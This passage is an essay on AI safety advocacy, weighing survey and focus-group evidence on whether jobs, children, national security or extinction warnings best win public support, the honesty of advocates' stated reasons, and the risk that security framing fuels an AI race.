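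Warning of extinction may still be a poor way to win support. In October 2025, Trippenbach and colleagues surveyed 1,063 Americans to find out which messages would make them most likely to act, for instance by signing a petition. Each person answered 15 questions, each time choosing the most and least compelling of 4 messages from a set of 18. Messages about jobs did best, followed by messages about children. Weapons of mass destruction, the closest theme to national security, did modestly well and appealed mainly to Trump voters and the oldest respondents. Extinction came last overall, though it ranked fourth of six themes among people aged 18 to 24.

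This method ranks messages by preference but doesn't measure their effect on opinions, because everyone saw a mixture of messages and there was no control group. The four researchers also work for advocacy and policy groups or a campaign agency. Their result is still compatible with Hoes and Gilardi's, since reading about extinction may not reduce concern about jobs even if a message about jobs is better at getting someone to sign a petition.

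A concrete incident may matter more than the choice of theme. In its first round of focus groups, Engagious presented warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei. Liberals found these fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. The second script described the Hugging Face attack instead, and participants found catastrophic risks much more believable. Engagious reports no effect size, and it also changed other parts of the script, so the attack may not explain the whole difference.

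### Should advocates say what they fear?

Trippenbach and colleagues recommend starting with concerns about jobs, children and relationships, then connecting them to wider reforms that would also reduce catastrophic risks. In a footnote, they write of people in AI safety that "we were all moved to action by the early warnings of mortal danger". An opponent could quote that footnote to parents who had joined a campaign for safer chatbots, and the parents might feel deceived if they learned that its organisers had mainly wanted a way to prevent extinction.

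Another objection is that milder reasons lead to milder laws. Trippenbach and colleagues think public anger over suicides linked to chatbots could produce safety tests, independent audits, liability rules and protection for whistleblowers. These reforms are useful, but none would locate a chip or stop a training run. The researchers themselves warn that a campaign might achieve only age limits for chatbots. Leahy and Alfour believe that policies which do not directly target superintelligence "will predictably fail" to deal with the worst risks.

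The usual reply is that people can have several reasons at once and give all of them. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* makes this case, citing Hoes and Gilardi's results. Leahy and Alfour's own article, for example, openly states their fear of extinction but also argues that careless AI companies help America's enemies. A reader who dismisses the first argument can still weigh the second, and nobody can accuse Leahy and Alfour of hiding anything.

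Advocates can check their own honesty by asking whether they would still support a policy if the reason they give in public were the only one. Someone who fears extinction can defend a register of large clusters on security grounds and pass this test, because the register costs little and would probably be worth having for security alone. Someone who defends a halt of several decades only by citing unemployment would probably fail. The policy's details would also suggest another motive, since a 16-chip threshold and limits on mathematical research make little sense as protection for workers.

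Candour therefore matters most for a long halt. It may not lose much support, because warnings about extinction did not reliably reduce other concerns in Hoes and Gilardi's experiments. But none of these studies made the comparison campaigners need, between an argument for a halt and the same argument with a warning about extinction added.

### When security becomes a reason to race

National security arguments can persuade people who distrust regulation, but may lead them to support faster development. Moving quickly looks like protection if the threat is a hostile country with better AI, but it worsens the threat of a system that nobody can contain, or of a war that the race itself might cause.

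Advocates cannot easily control which of these threats their audience thinks of. Leahy and Alfour complain that American companies publish valuable research, lose employees to Chinese competitors and fail to protect their models from theft. A reader could accept all of this and conclude that the government should put the laboratories under military guard and try to win the AI race.

Both responses appear in the history of nuclear weapons. In 1946 the United States proposed international control of atomic energy under the Baruch Plan, but the plan failed and an arms race followed. By the 1960s, however, a group of technical and social scientists had begun to persuade American officials that defences against ballistic missiles would make nuclear deterrence less stable. Stix and Maas credit the group with helping to make possible the 1972 treaty that limited those defences. They attribute the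 group's success partly to its agreement on a specific policy and its links with Soviet scientists. The group's security argument for restraint worked, although the United States left the treaty thirty years later.

Some conservative men in Engagious's focus groups feared that American rules would not bind China. Most of those men wanted a binding international agreement, so this fear does not always lead people to favour a race. But the groups were small, and participants had just heard a script in favour of safety rules. Politicians who hear mainly about Chinese progress may react differently.

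Security arguments can also change the kind of monitoring a government builds. Officials who see China as the main threat have good reason to track its chips secretly and to keep information about their own data centres classified. That would help them notice a Chinese advance, but it would not give China the assurance it needs before joining a halt.
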